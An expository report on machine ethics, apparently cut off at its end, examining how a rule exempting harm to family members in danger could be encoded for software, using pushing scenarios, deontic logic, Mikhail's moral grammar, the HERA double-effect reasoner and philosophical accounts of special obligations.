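# Encoding Moral Exemptions for Family Members in Machine-Readable Ethical Rules

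## The problem and the terms it needs

Researchers in machine ethics, a field that combines computer science and moral philosophy, try to build machines that take right and wrong into account when they act. Some of them write explicit moral rules that a program can apply, and they soon run into exceptions. Most people would agree that pushing someone is wrong, but also that a father who shoves his daughter out of the path of a car does right, even if she bruises her arm. People hold both judgments without stating how they fit together, but a program that forbids pushing will also forbid the father's shove unless someone writes down the difference.

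The two judgments appear early in life. In *Moral Complexity in Middle Childhood*, Jambon and Smetana (2014) told 76 children aged 5 to 11 stories in which an actor either simply harmed someone or did harm to prevent an injury. Children of every age condemned the plain harm, but older children were more forgiving of harm that prevented injury. In *Children’s Evaluations of Necessary Harm*, Noh, Jambon and colleagues (2020) found that children judged necessary harm to be worse when the victim was a disliked peer than when the victim was a friend. This finding doesn't establish anything about kinship, but it suggests that a personal tie can affect how children judge necessary harm.

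### The six standard cases

An exemption is a condition under which a rule stops forbidding an act it otherwise forbids. The rule here forbids pushing people, and people tend to phrase the exemption as something like "harm to a family member in danger is allowed, but harm to a stranger is not." Six cases show how much this wording leaves unspecified. In these cases, "the agent" is the person who pushes, "relative" means a relative of the agent, and any danger comes from an oncoming car.

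| Case | Whom the agent pushes | Who is in danger | Who benefits | Tie to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| 2 | A relative | Nobody | Nobody | Kin |
| 3 | A relative, clear of the car, with a bruise | That relative | That relative | Kin |
| 4 | A stranger, clear of the car, with a bruise | That stranger | That stranger | None |
| 5a | A stranger, as a shield | A relative | The relative | Kin to the person saved, none to the person harmed |
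| 5b | A stranger, aside, on the way to the rescue | A relative | The relative | Kin to the person saved, none to the person harmed |
| 6 | Whichever of two people the agent chooses to save | A relative and a stranger | The one the agent saves | Kin to one of the two |

Cases 3 and 4 are a minimal pair, meaning two test cases that differ in only one fact, which here is kinship. Cases 5a and 5b differ in how the harm comes about. In 5a the stranger's body protects the relative, whereas in 5b the agent would reach the relative just as well if the stranger were absent. This difference matters under the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a good result but impermissible as the means to it (Ocampo and Phillips, 2022, *Consent and the Doctrine of Double Effect*).

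### Three readings of one sentence

Someone who says that harming a family member in danger is allowed may mean cases where the person harmed is also the one who benefits. For example, the father bruises his daughter to save her from being hit by the car, and nobody else is involved. This is the same-person reading, and it applies to Case 3.

On the third-party reading, somebody else gets hurt so that a relative does not, as in both versions of Case 5. People who say they would do anything for their family often mean something like this, although they may balk at the human shield.

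The sentence can also be read as a rule about rescue order, which is hardly about harm. In Case 6, two people are in the road, the agent has time to help only one, and he chooses his own relative. The push itself may cause no more than a bruise, and the stranger's loss comes from the agent helping someone else.

Taken literally, the sentence serves none of these speakers well. Its second half forbids the bruise in Case 4, where the agent saves a stranger's life. It also forbids Case 5, which a speaker with the third-party reading in mind meant to allow. It doesn't settle Case 6 unless leaving a person in the road counts as harming him. Neither half covers Case 2, because the person pushed is neither a stranger nor in danger, so only the background rule against pushing decides it.

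The importance of kinship also differs between the readings. On the rescue-order reading, it is the only difference between the two people in the road. On the third-party reading, it must matter enough to weigh against an injury to an outsider. On the same-person reading, it may not matter at all, given how closely Case 4 resembles Case 3. A rule written with only the father and daughter in mind can therefore give the right result in Case 3 and the wrong one in every other case.

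### Prohibition, obligation and permission

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. The usual approach, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), takes obligation as basic and defines the rest from it. Write OB *p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬ for "not". Then:

- *p* is permissible when ¬OB ¬*p*: there is no obligation that *p* not happen.
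- *p* is impermissible when OB ¬*p*: there is an obligation that *p* not happen.

Let *p* be "the agent pushes the stranger" in Case 1. To prohibit the push is to oblige the agent not to do it.

Calling the push in Case 3 permissible in this sense means only that the father has no obligation to hold back. He may also have an obligation to push, in which case he breaks a rule if he stands and watches. Or the push may be optional, meaning that neither pushing nor holding back is obligatory. The word "allowed" covers both possibilities, so the writer of a rule has to specify which one is meant. Optional acts need not be morally indifferent. Some are supererogatory, meaning that they go beyond duty, and a push that puts the agent himself under the wheels might be one of them.

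On the traditional scheme, every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or impermissible, but actual rule books have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of storing a person's search data on a website before any law dealt with the practice, when the authorities had neither allowed nor banned it. Permission is therefore divided into two kinds. An act has strong permission if some rule grants it, and weak permission if no rule forbids it. Suppose the only rule is "do not push strangers". Case 2, in which the agent knocks his brother across the kitchen for fun, then has weak permission because the rule doesn't mention brothers. Adding "you may push a relative clear of a vehicle" gives Case 3 strong permission but leaves Case 2 with only weak permission.

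### Exemption, override and excuse

A rule book can treat a push more leniently in several ways, with different consequences for the person who pushed. An exemption means that the rule does not apply to the act. If the rule against pushing exempts rescues of relatives, the father in Case 3 has not broken it and has nothing to answer for.

An override leaves a rule in force but lets a stronger one defeat it. The standard illustration in deontic logic is a person who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch and whose child starts choking. The obligation to keep the appointment still holds, but the obligation to get the child to a hospital outweighs it. Someone who thinks the agent in Case 5b may knock the stranger aside could likewise say that the duty not to shove him applied all along, that something weightier defeated it, and that the agent owes him at least an apology. A program needs a priority,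 a stated ordering of the two rules, to get that result.

*Justification and Excuse* (Ferzan, 2011) explains that in criminal law, justifications and excuses both come after the defendant has admitted to the offense or been found to have committed it. A justification makes the act right, while an excuse removes the blame but leaves the act wrong. If the agent in Case 5a drags a stranger in front of his relative in blind panic, even people who are certain he did wrong could think he has an excuse.

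Confusing justifications with excuses matters in practice because people treat permissions as guidance. *Justification versus Excuse*, a section of a criminal-law textbook, gives the example of a battered woman who is considering whether to kill her abusive partner in his sleep. Advocates of the distinction argue that the law should classify her choice as justifiable, excusable or criminal, since people ought to choose justifiable acts and avoid those that are wrongful but excusable. The same argument applies to a machine that chooses its next act from those its rules permit. If the rule writer encodes the panic excuse as an exemption, the machine will be permitted to use passers-by as shields.

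Scholars disagree about where to draw the line between justification and excuse. In *Justifications and excuses*, Baron asks whether a person who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or an excuse. Suppose an agent hears an engine, sees his sister in the road and throws her to the curb, but the engine belongs to a parked van. The agent believed he was in Case 3 when he was actually in Case 2. Ferzan distinguishes three views, on which justification depends on the facts (objective), the actor's beliefs (subjective) or both (dual). Whoever writes a machine's rule takes a side, knowingly or not, when deciding whether the entry "in danger" records the danger or the agent's belief in it.

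### Special obligations and agent-relative reasons

A special obligation is a duty that a person owes to particular people because of a relationship and does not owe to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts it with a natural duty, which everyone owes to everyone. Someone at a bar who knows that the woman on the next stool has poison in her drink has a natural duty to warn her, as would anyone else with the same knowledge and the same chance to do so. The agent in Case 4 is in a similar position, because he happens to be the one within reach. The agent in Case 6 has a natural duty toward both people in the road and, if special obligations to kin exist (philosophers argue about what could ground them), a further duty toward the one who is kin.

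Special obligations give rise to reasons of a particular form, which philosophers call agent-relative. Thomas Nagel proposed a formal test for them in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates it with a pair of principles about making people happy. With rescue in place of happiness, for any person *p* and act *A*, they become:

- If *A* will save someone, *p* has a reason to do *A*.
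- If *A* will save *p*'s relative, *p* has a reason to do *A*.

In the principle about relatives, *p* appears in the condition, so the reason refers back to the person who has it. This makes the reason agent-relative. The principle about saving someone has no such reference, so its reason is agent-neutral. Philip Pettit's version of the test is grammatical. A reason is agent-relative if stating it in full requires a pronoun that refers back to the agent, as in "it is to the advantage of *his* children".

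Changing the agent in Case 6 shows the difference. A passer-by with no tie to either person has an agent-neutral reason to save each of them, but no agent-relative reason to save either. The stranger's mother has an agent-relative reason to save the stranger, whom the original agent would have left.

A programmer therefore has to encode "relative" as a relation between two people, rather than a label on one person like "adult". The program cannot look up that relation until it has a record of who is acting.

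### What makes a rule machine-readable

In *Cracking the Code*, an OECD study of government rules, Mohun and Roberts (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Machine-readable information has a structure that a computer can process without losing the meaning. A machine-consumable rule is written in code, or something like code, so that software can act on it, for example by applying the eligibility criteria for a benefit. An exemption for pushing has to be both, and this report uses "machine-readable" to mean both.

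A machine that applies such a rule is an explicit ethical agent. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, uses the term for systems with moral premises directly in their programming or reasoning. An autopilot designed to be safe is only implicitly ethical, because none of its code is about right and wrong.

A rule of this kind needs a fixed vocabulary to start with. Genet, a format that Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, designed for storing ethical theories as structured text, fits the ban on killing into one line:

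`<principle morality="false" subject="patients" specification="kill"/>`

Here "false" marks the act as bad, "kill" names it, and "patients" are the beings other than the agent who count morally. The subject slot can hold only the agent, the patients, or all of them. None of these singles out the agent's relatives, so the slot cannot encode a family exemption.

The rule also needs facts as input and a procedure that returns a verdict. Rautenbach and Keet describe a reasoner by Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues that takes in a set of true-or-false statements and returns a true-or-false answer with an explanation. Given the facts that a person is a European citizen and that someone processed her data unlawfully, it derives that a wrong took place and that the data ought to be erased. A person or a sensor has to supply those facts.

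A family exemption on the same-person reading fits into two lines, where A is the agent and B is the person A pushes:

```
forbidden(push(A,B)) if not exempt(push(A,B))
exempt(push(A,B)) if relative(B,A) and in_danger(B) and clears(push(A,B),B)
```

The last condition, `clears`, holds when the push takes B out of danger. To judge a push, the program tries to establish all three conditions in the lower line and returns "forbidden" if any of them fails. Case 1 fails on kinship and Case 2 on danger. Case 3 meets every condition, so the push is not forbidden. Case 4 fails only on kinship, so the program forbids the agent to push a stranger out of the way of a car. It also forbids both versions of Case 5, without checking the danger to the relative, because neither line includes a third person. In Case 6 it allows the agent to push the relative clear but forbids the same push for the stranger.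 It requires neither push, so an agent who stays on the sidewalk breaks no rule.

These lines illustrate the form of a rule, and changing the verdicts is easy. Deleting `relative(B,A)` would lift the ban in Case 4, and adding a third variable would let the rule cover Case 5. Deciding which changes to make is harder, as is defining `relative`, `in_danger` and `clears` precisely.

Anyone who wants to write the exemption well therefore has to describe the push in enough detail for a program to tell a rescue from an assault, decide what difference kinship makes, and define "relative" and "danger". They then have to choose an encoding, which could be rules with exceptions, numerical weights, examples for a system to learn from, or plain language for it to read, and then test it.

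## Describing the push so that a machine can tell rescue from assault

### Changing one fact at a time

The two-line program for the family exemption forbids an agent to push a stranger out of the way of a car only because the stranger is not a relative. We can test whether kinship should matter by changing one fact at a time. In Case 1, the agent pushes a stranger who is in no danger, which is wrong. If the person pushed is instead the agent's brother (Case 2), the push is still wrong. If the agent pushes a stranger clear of an oncoming car (Case 4), the push is right, and it is still right if the person in danger is the agent's brother (Case 3).

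| | No danger | Danger that the push removes |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Case 1: wrong | Case 4: right |
| Relative | Case 2: wrong | Case 3: right |

Whether a push is acceptable depends on danger (the columns), not kinship (the rows). A rule that exempts only endangered relatives gets three of the four cells right, which may be why it seems sound to someone thinking of the father and daughter.

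Experimental subjects agree about the stranger. In *Any Animal Whatever* (2013), the legal scholar John Mikhail describes a reversal of the footbridge problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone throws a large man off a bridge into its path. In Mikhail's version, the man is already in the train's path, and a bystander can save him only by throwing him clear, knowing that he will be hurt when he lands. The vast majority of subjects found this permissible. May (2014) reports in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, a review of such experiments, that only 12 percent of participants in a large online study approved of throwing the man in the standard version. Mikhail mentions no family tie between the thrower and the man, unlike versions of the trolley problem that put the agent's brother on the track. His result therefore directly supports only the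 verdict in Case 4. It also supports the verdict in Case 3 if we assume, as few would dispute, that being related doesn't make a rescue worse.

A push can be wrong even when the stranger is in danger. The agent in Case 4 might push the stranger farther into the car's path, or break his neck to spare him a scrape from a slow bicycle. The agent might also fail to notice the car, shove the stranger out of spite and save him by luck. May describes an experiment by Liane Young and colleagues that included a story in which Grace puts a white substance in her friend's coffee. The researchers varied both what she believed it was and what it really was. Participants tended to condemn Grace if she believed it was poison, even when it was sugar and the friend lived, and to find her act permissible if she believed it was sugar, even when the friend died. By that standard the spiteful shove is wrong although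 it saves a life, so a program's input must include the agent's beliefs and aims as well as the movements of bodies.

### Mikhail's model: from a scene to a verdict

Mikhail proposes that people make such judgments by unconsciously applying rules to acts, much as speakers apply grammar to sentences. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he argues that two rules, a prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect, explain people's judgments about a large class of trolley problems.

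In the model, the mind takes a story or a scene and first orders the events in time, then works out which caused which, marks the effects as good or bad, and infers which effects the agent intended. The result is a structural description, a tree that starts from the agent's bodily movement and adds what he did by means of it, with side effects on separate branches. The moral rules then apply to this description rather than to the raw scene.

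For battery, Mikhail borrows the definition in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. A programmer could write its five elements like this, where A is the agent and B is the person A pushes:

```
battery(A,B) if moves(A) and intends_contact(A,B) and harmful_contact(B)
                and not consents(B) and not privileged(A)
```

The movement is only what the agent voluntarily does with his body. In a push, the act is straightening his arms, and everything after that, including the touch, is a consequence. The contact is harmful if it causes any pain or physical impairment, so a bruise is enough. Contact also includes indirect cases, such as kicking the horse someone is riding or pulling away a chair as someone sits down, so a program that checked only for one body touching another would miss many assaults.

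The agent must also intend the contact to be harmful or offensive. In American law, a person intends a result if he is trying to bring it about or is substantially certain that it will follow. By that definition, a golfer who tries to hit a ball across a pond, certain it will fall short, intends to lose it in the water. Mikhail therefore distinguishes purposeful battery, in which harmful contact is the agent's goal, from knowing battery, in which the agent only believes that it will happen.

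Consent can be express, implied or hypothetical. Boxers give express consent to being hit. Implied consent is what a reasonable person would infer from someone's conduct, such as holding out an arm in a vaccination line. Hypothetical consent requires no conduct, only that a reasonable person in the same position would have agreed if asked. This is why emergency staff may operate on an unconscious accident victim. Mikhail explains the case of the man thrown clear of the train by hypothetical consent, although May calls the case "Implied Consent". The difference matters to a programmer because the evidence for implied consent is what the person did, while hypothetical consent has to be judged from what the push would spare him.

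Privilege, the last element, covers other legal permissions to use force, such as defending oneself or someone else.

In Case 3 the father voluntarily straightens his arms, and his daughter lands on the curb with a bruise. He is nearly certain that the push will bruise her, though he isn't trying to. That knowledge is enough for a prima facie case of knowing battery, meaning the act is wrong unless a defense applies. The daughter may not have seen the car, so she has given neither express nor implied consent. But anyone in her position would accept a bruise to avoid being run over. This hypothetical consent is a defense, so the push is not a battery.

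Replacing the daughter with a stranger doesn't change the result of any step, because none of the five elements mentions family. In Cases 1 and 2, nobody would have agreed to a pointless shove that hurts, so the prima facie case stands. In Case 5a, the stranger would hardly agree to be a shield, and the agent wants the car to hit him because that protects the relative, which makes the act purposeful battery. Mikhail cites a survey in which the philosophers Boorse and Sorensen asked their students about similar acts. In one pair of stories, a woman either ducks a bullet, which kills the person behind her, or pulls that person in front of her. The survey found that 84 percent of the students thought ducking was not immoral and sacrificing the other person was. The people in these stories were saving themselves, so the survey doesn't show whether saving a relative could justify using a stranger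 as a shield.

So far the model permits the father to push but does not require it. Mikhail's model also contains a rescue principle, which forbids letting someone die or suffer serious misfortune when the agent could easily prevent it without endangering himself or doing another wrong. If the push puts the father at no risk, this principle requires him to push, and it requires the same of the stranger in Case 4. However, as Weinrib (1980) explains in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, common-law countries impose no duty to rescue unless a special relationship links the rescuer and the person in danger. A machine that followed the common law could therefore permit both pushes but require only the father's.

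All of this describes how people judge. Greene (2016) points out in *Solving the Trolley Problem* that such a description can become a norm only if people ought to respond to the features they do respond to. It is easy to accept that they should respond to danger and consent, but harder to accept that they should respond to whether harm is a means or a side effect.

### HERA: a push as a set of equations

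In 2017 Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, presented software that can apply that distinction. HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a library of programs that evaluate an action under several moral principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. Its input is a causal agency model, which has six parts:

- *A*, the actions, including refraining
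- *C*, the possible consequences, each either true or false
- *F*, equations stating what brings about each consequence
- *I*, a list of what the agent intends by each action
- *u*, a whole number for each action and consequence, positive if it is good and negative if it is bad
- *W*, the agent's options, each consisting of exactly one action

The equations may not run in circles, so the program can always work out the consequences from the action. Case 3 might look like this, with illustrative values:

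```
actions:     push, refrain
equations:   clear := push      bruise := push
intentions:  I(push) = {push, clear}
values:      u(push) = 0    u(clear) = +10    u(bruise) = -1
```

In the equations, the daughter gets clear of the car if and only if her father pushes her, and she gets a bruise only if he pushes her.

HERA also needs a definition of causing. One fact is a but-for cause of another if both are true and the second would not have been true without the first. To test this, the program sets the first fact to false, overriding its equation, and recalculates the rest.

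Double effect then permits an action *a* if it meets five conditions:

1. The act is not bad in itself: *u*(*a*) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends no consequence with a negative value.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with a positive value.
4. No negative consequence of the act is a but-for cause of a positive one.
5. The values of the consequences that the act causes add up to more than zero.

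Suppose that in Case 5a the agent drags the stranger in front of the relative. The car breaks the stranger's leg (−6), but the relative, who would otherwise have died, survives (+10). In Case 5b, suppose the agent shoves the stranger aside, bruising him (−1), and reaches the relative in time (+10). The drag, the shove and the stranger's being out of the way have no value in themselves.

```
Case 5a:  struck := drag     safe := struck
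Case 5b:  aside := shove     bruise := shove     safe := aside
```

| Condition | Case 3 | Case 5a | Case 5b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act not bad in itself | Met | Met | Met |
| No harm intended | Met | Met, if the agent's list contains only the act and the rescue | Met |
| Some good intended | Met | Met | Met |
| Harm not a means to the good | Met | Failed | Met |
| Good outweighs harm | Met: 10 − 1 = 9 | Met: 10 − 6 = 4 | Met: 10 − 1 = 9 |
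| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

The condition on means separates rescue from assault. If the program deletes the bruise in Case 3 but leaves the push, the daughter still gets clear. Deleting the stranger's bruise in Case 5b also leaves the relative safe. In Case 5a, however, the relative is safe only because the car strikes the stranger, so deleting that harm also deletes the good. If the car killed the stranger, the sum would be zero and the act would fail on balance too. Counting a relative's life for more than a stranger's could make the sum positive, but the act would still fail the condition on means, which depends only on which consequences are good and which are bad.

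The but-for test gives an odd result when the harm would have happened anyway. Lindner and colleagues describe an overloaded boat that will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. HERA permits throwing him because he would drown either way, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. By the same reasoning, HERA would let the agent in Case 5a use a stranger as a shield if the car was going to hit the stranger anyway. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, and states the condition on means without limiting it to harms that the act causes. On that wording, the agent may not use the stranger as a shield, because the relative's safety still depends on the car hitting the stranger.

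Other formalizations differ on how to weigh good against harm. *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2016) proposes comparing facts one by one instead of adding them up. Under its "democratic criterion", each bad fact must be proportionate to at least one good fact. Suppose the agent in Case 5b bruises eleven bystanders on his way to the relative. HERA's sum is 10 − 11 = −1, so it forbids the act. Under the democratic criterion, any number of bruised bystanders would be acceptable, because each bruise is small compared with a life.

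HERA's conditions for double effect also don't require comparing an act with gentler ones. A hard shove still scores 9 and passes even if a shout would have gotten the daughter out of the road. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) adds to double effect the requirement that a harmful action be unavoidable. An exemption for pushing needs a similar requirement, or it will permit a machine to knock people down even when a warning would be enough.

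It is uncertain whether ordinary moral thinking contains the doctrine of double effect. May reviews experiments on two versions of the trolley problem in which diverting the train kills one man and saves five. In the version called Loop, the man's body stops the train, and 56 percent of participants in the large online study approved of diverting it. In the other version, a heavy object behind him would have stopped the train anyway, and 72 percent approved. This difference fits the doctrine, but it is much smaller than the gap between the 85 percent who would divert a train in the standard trolley problem and the 12 percent who would throw a man off the bridge. Some later experiments found no difference between the two versions. Others, using different stories, found that people judge harm to be worse when it is a means, though often only slightly. The case against the human shield is stronger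 than the case for the general doctrine, because participants also object to harm inflicted by physical force, and dragging a stranger in front of a car both uses him as a means and harms him by force.

### Where kinship can still matter

HERA's equations don't identify people or record how they are related. In the models above, `bruise` and `safe` aren't assigned to anyone. Lindner and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach, because some principles depend on whether the person who suffers a harm also gains from the act. This is why Cases 3 and 5b both score 9, although the daughter gets something in return for her bruise and the stranger gets nothing. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) extends HERA by adding named people to the model. The program can then check whether an action treats a given person, such as "Bob", as a means,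 as an end, or both. This lets a rule distinguish bruising someone for his own sake from bruising him for someone else's, without mentioning family.

Kinship can still affect the verdict indirectly, for example through authority. The privileges Mikhail lists include the use of reasonable force to discipline children. A father who pulls his small daughter away from a stranger's birthday cake may be within his rights, while a passer-by who did the same probably would not be. This is an exception to the pattern in Cases 1 and 2, because the tie makes a difference even though nobody is in danger. But the tie that matters is the parental role. An adult has no such authority over his brother, and a foster parent may have it over a child who is not a blood relation. A condition such as `has_authority_over(A,B)` captures this better than `relative(B,A)`.

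Family members also touch each other in ways that strangers do not. The *Restatement* calls a contact offensive if it offends a reasonable sense of personal dignity, judged by the social customs of the time and place. A light shove that would offend a stranger may be ordinary play between brothers. Battery requires an intent to make harmful or offensive contact, so the agent in a mild version of Case 2 might not commit it even if his brother stumbles and is bruised.

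A relative may also know better what the person would agree to. Hypothetical consent depends on what a reasonable person in that position would accept, and the position may include facts that a bystander can't see. A woman may know that her father has brittle bones, so a fall could hurt him more than a glancing blow from a slow car. Or she may know that he is a stunt performer rehearsing with the driver. Kinship is only evidence of such knowledge, and not always good evidence, since a nurse or a roommate may know more than an estranged cousin. The rule should therefore depend on what the agent knows about the person's condition and wishes, however the agent learned it.

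### How much depends on the description

The main criticism of such models is that the person who describes the push partly decides the verdict, so two modelers could describe the same push in good faith and get opposite answers. HERA does not derive its equations from observation. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the concern that a human has to build the causal models in advance and that the machine cannot revise them when it gets new information.

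This can happen when the modeler assigns a value to the act. A modeler who believes that pushing is wrong might set *u*(push) to −1. Case 3 then fails the requirement that the act not be bad in itself, however much good results. Lindner and colleagues face the same choice with a care robot that lies to a patient to get him to exercise, where the modeler can give the negative value either to the lie or to the false belief it causes. HERA forbids the lie either way, but in Case 3 the choice reverses the verdict. Bonnemains and colleagues must also classify each decision as good, neutral or bad by nature before applying their version of double effect. They classify pushing the man off the footbridge as bad and acknowledge that such classifications are complex and depend on context.

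The equations leave room for disagreement too. In Case 5b, a modeler could replace "aside" and "bruise" with a single fact, "knocked down", and give it a negative value:

```
knocked_down := shove     safe := knocked_down
```

The harm is now a means to the rescue, so HERA forbids the shove. Mikhail describes a similar act in just this way. In a story by Cushman and colleagues, a man named Connor pushes an injured visitor off an oxygen line to restore the air supply of five other people, and Mikhail counts the push as purposeful battery used as a means. A modeler could also make Case 5a look better than it is:

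```
in_front := drag     struck := in_front     safe := in_front
```

Here the relative is safe because the stranger is standing in front of him, and the broken leg is a side effect, so HERA permits using the stranger as a human shield.

The way a logic handles intention can also make a rescue count as intended harm. Suppose the father in Case 3 is certain that his daughter will get clear if and only if she gets a bruise. In a logic where anyone who intends one thing also intends whatever he believes is equivalent to it, the father intends the bruise, and the push violates the ban on intended harm. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that this rule is too strong, because people do not intend every side effect they foresee, and proposes a logic without it. HERA avoids the problem by having the modeler list the intentions, but its verdict then depends on that list.

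Defenders of these models can reply that the equations are claims about what would happen, so evidence can prove them wrong. If the car in Case 5a somehow passed through the stranger and hit the relative behind him, the equation `safe := in_front` would be false. If the stranger in Case 5b landed unhurt on a mattress, the agent could still get past, so "knocked down" should be split into two variables, one for whether the stranger is out of the way and one for whether he is hurt. Modelers should disagree less often if they split a variable whenever one part of it could happen without the other.

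Ward and colleagues devised a similar test for the intentions of AI agents. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says in practical terms that an agent caused an outcome intentionally if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. If the stranger in Case 5b were certain to get a bruise, the agent would still shove him to get past, so the agent does not intend the bruise. If the stranger's body were certain to stop the car in Case 5a, the agent would have no reason to drag him anywhere, so the agent does intend the body to stop the car. The result still depends on how the modeler words the outcome. If the guaranteed outcome is only that the stranger breaks his leg somehow, perhaps by falling off a ladder, the agent would still need a shield, and the test would count the broken leg as unintended. The modeler therefore has to describe the harm as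 it figures in the agent's plan.

Some psychological research supports the idea that people settle on a description of an act before they judge it. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that many patterns in moral judgment come from nonmoral processes, especially how people attribute causes and intentions. If so, a modeler could copy those processes without building in a moral conclusion. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) study how people infer intentions when an act has more than one salient effect, as the father's push does. They propose that people rely on prior knowledge about intentions, including a presumption that agents mean well. That presumption would lead people to see the daughter's escape as the father's aim and the bruise as a side effect.

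Other evidence suggests that description and verdict are harder to separate. May cites research by Joshua Knobe indicating that people's moral judgments affect which side effects they consider intentional. He also mentions a possible flaw in the original Loop experiment, which called the man on the track a "heavy object" in one version but not the other. That wording may have made the victim seem less human and changed how participants judged the act.

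A program might infer intentions from behavior instead of relying on a modeler's list of them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) does this with an "intention quotient", which measures where the probability that an agent brings about an outcome falls between the lowest and highest probabilities it could have achieved. A single push would give this method little evidence, because the father raises both the chance that his daughter escapes and the chance that she is bruised. More cases would help, particularly ones in which he could save her without hurting her.

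When two descriptions remain plausible, the program can keep both. In Lindner and colleagues' method, a machine assigns a probability to each causal agency model and adds up the probabilities of those that permit the action. If it assigns 70 percent to the model of Case 5b in which the bruise is a side effect and 30 percent to the one in which knocking the stranger down is the means, its confidence that the shove is permissible would be 70 percent. However, Lindner and colleagues applied the method only to uncertainty about values and left uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

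## Deciding whether kinship permits, excuses or requires harm

In Cases 3 and 4, the person who gets the bruise also escapes the car, so what that person would accept can justify the push. Cases 5 and 6 lack this justification because the stranger who serves as a shield (5a), gets knocked aside (5b) or stays in the road while the agent saves someone else (6) gets nothing in return. If the agent may do these things because he is saving a relative, the relationship itself has to justify them. The rule-writer then has to decide why kinship can justify harm, and how much.

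### Where a duty to relatives could come from

Promises are the easiest special obligations to explain, because people choose to make them. Voluntarists think all special obligations arise by choice, and they can extend this explanation to spouses, who make vows, and to friends, who gradually commit themselves to each other. Family obligations are harder to explain this way. The philosopher Diane Jeske did not choose to be her mother's daughter or her brother's sister, and she asks why such facts should give her duties beyond those she owes to everyone. A father arguably took on his duties by becoming a parent, but his daughter made no comparable choice. A voluntarist program might therefore give the father a special reason to save his daughter in Case 6 but give her none to save him.

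Some philosophers reply that social roles carry obligations whether or not anyone chose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that the commandant of a concentration camp also had a role with duties attached, and those duties had no moral force. A role has to be worth occupying before it can bind anyone, so perhaps the obligations come from the value of the relationship.

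Samuel Scheffler argues that people have good reason to value some relationships for their own sake, and that part of valuing a relationship is seeing it as a source of special obligations. People therefore have good reason to see themselves as having such obligations. His argument depends on what counts as a relationship. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, some neighbors start a reading group and declare everyone on the west side of town a member. Taking part would be good for everybody, but a resident who stays home hardly violates a duty.

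In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, Lazar lists joy, solace, affection, mutual understanding, shared history and self-sacrifice as qualities that make a relationship valuable. He limits his argument to good examples of close relationships, since many families show few of these qualities. On his view, a brother the agent hasn't spoken to in twenty years could have a weaker claim than a close friend.

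Dependence is another possible ground. John Stuart Mill thought that few hurts are worse than being let down in an hour of need by someone you have always relied on. Henry Sidgwick added that natural affection leads people to do good for those close to them, and that others come to expect it. But these arguments derive the duty to relatives from a general duty to do good. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if helping a friend would produce *x* units of good and helping a stranger *x* + 1, the agent should help the stranger unless there are further effects to consider. Dependence also doesn't distinguish between the two people in Case 6, because both need the agent equally at that moment, so only a history of reliance could favor the relative.

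Under these accounts, a program would check for different facts, such as a commitment, a good relationship or a history of reliance. Shared blood is not what matters in any of them, so a condition like `relative(B,A)` is at best a stand-in for the fact that does.

### Saving one of two people

Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, he has what Williams called "one thought too many". The man's wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough to motivate him.

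The objection seems to threaten any rule for Case 6, since a rule supplies exactly the extra thought. Lazar answers that whether the extra thought is out of place depends on who loses out. A father who gives something up for his son would be petty to cite the value of their relationship. But when someone else loses out, "he's my son" is not enough to justify the choice to that person. A rule for Case 6 is part of what the agent could say to the stranger's family afterward, and he doesn't need to think of it while running into the road.

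Whether he can justify the choice is a separate question. Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results, treat the two rescues in Case 6 as equally good if each saves one life, so they can permit the agent either to save his relative or to leave her and make the other rescue. They disagree with Lazar when more strangers are in danger. In one of his examples, a woman with a single missile can stop either a meteor heading for her daughter or one heading for five strangers. Lazar is sure that she may save her daughter and inclined to think that she must, but a consequentialist would tell her to save the five.

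Lazar supports his view with a comparison he credits to Simon Keller. If meteors threatened the only copies of two people's book manuscripts, and one author used the one available missile to save the other's book, we would admire the sacrifice. But we would not admire a father who saved someone else's son instead of his own.

Peter Railton replies that consequentialists should develop the dispositions that sustain loving relationships, because these relationships do a great deal of good, even though the dispositions will sometimes lead to an act with slightly worse results. Richard Arneson accepts the implication that it can be right to acquire a disposition to do wrong. On this view, the mother who saves her daughter instead of the five does wrong but doesn't deserve blame, so she has an excuse rather than the justification Lazar gives her.

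Impartialists also object on the stranger's behalf. Someone with a devoted family nearby already has more help to count on than someone who is alone, and special obligations widen the gap. The history of racism and religious bigotry also gives reason to distrust anyone who puts "his own" first. Defenders of partiality have to explain why a family tie should count when race should not. Lazar can answer that a shared life gives people reasons that shared ancestry does not, but this answer does not justify a rule based only on a family tree.

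### Scheffler's multiplier and the rich uncle

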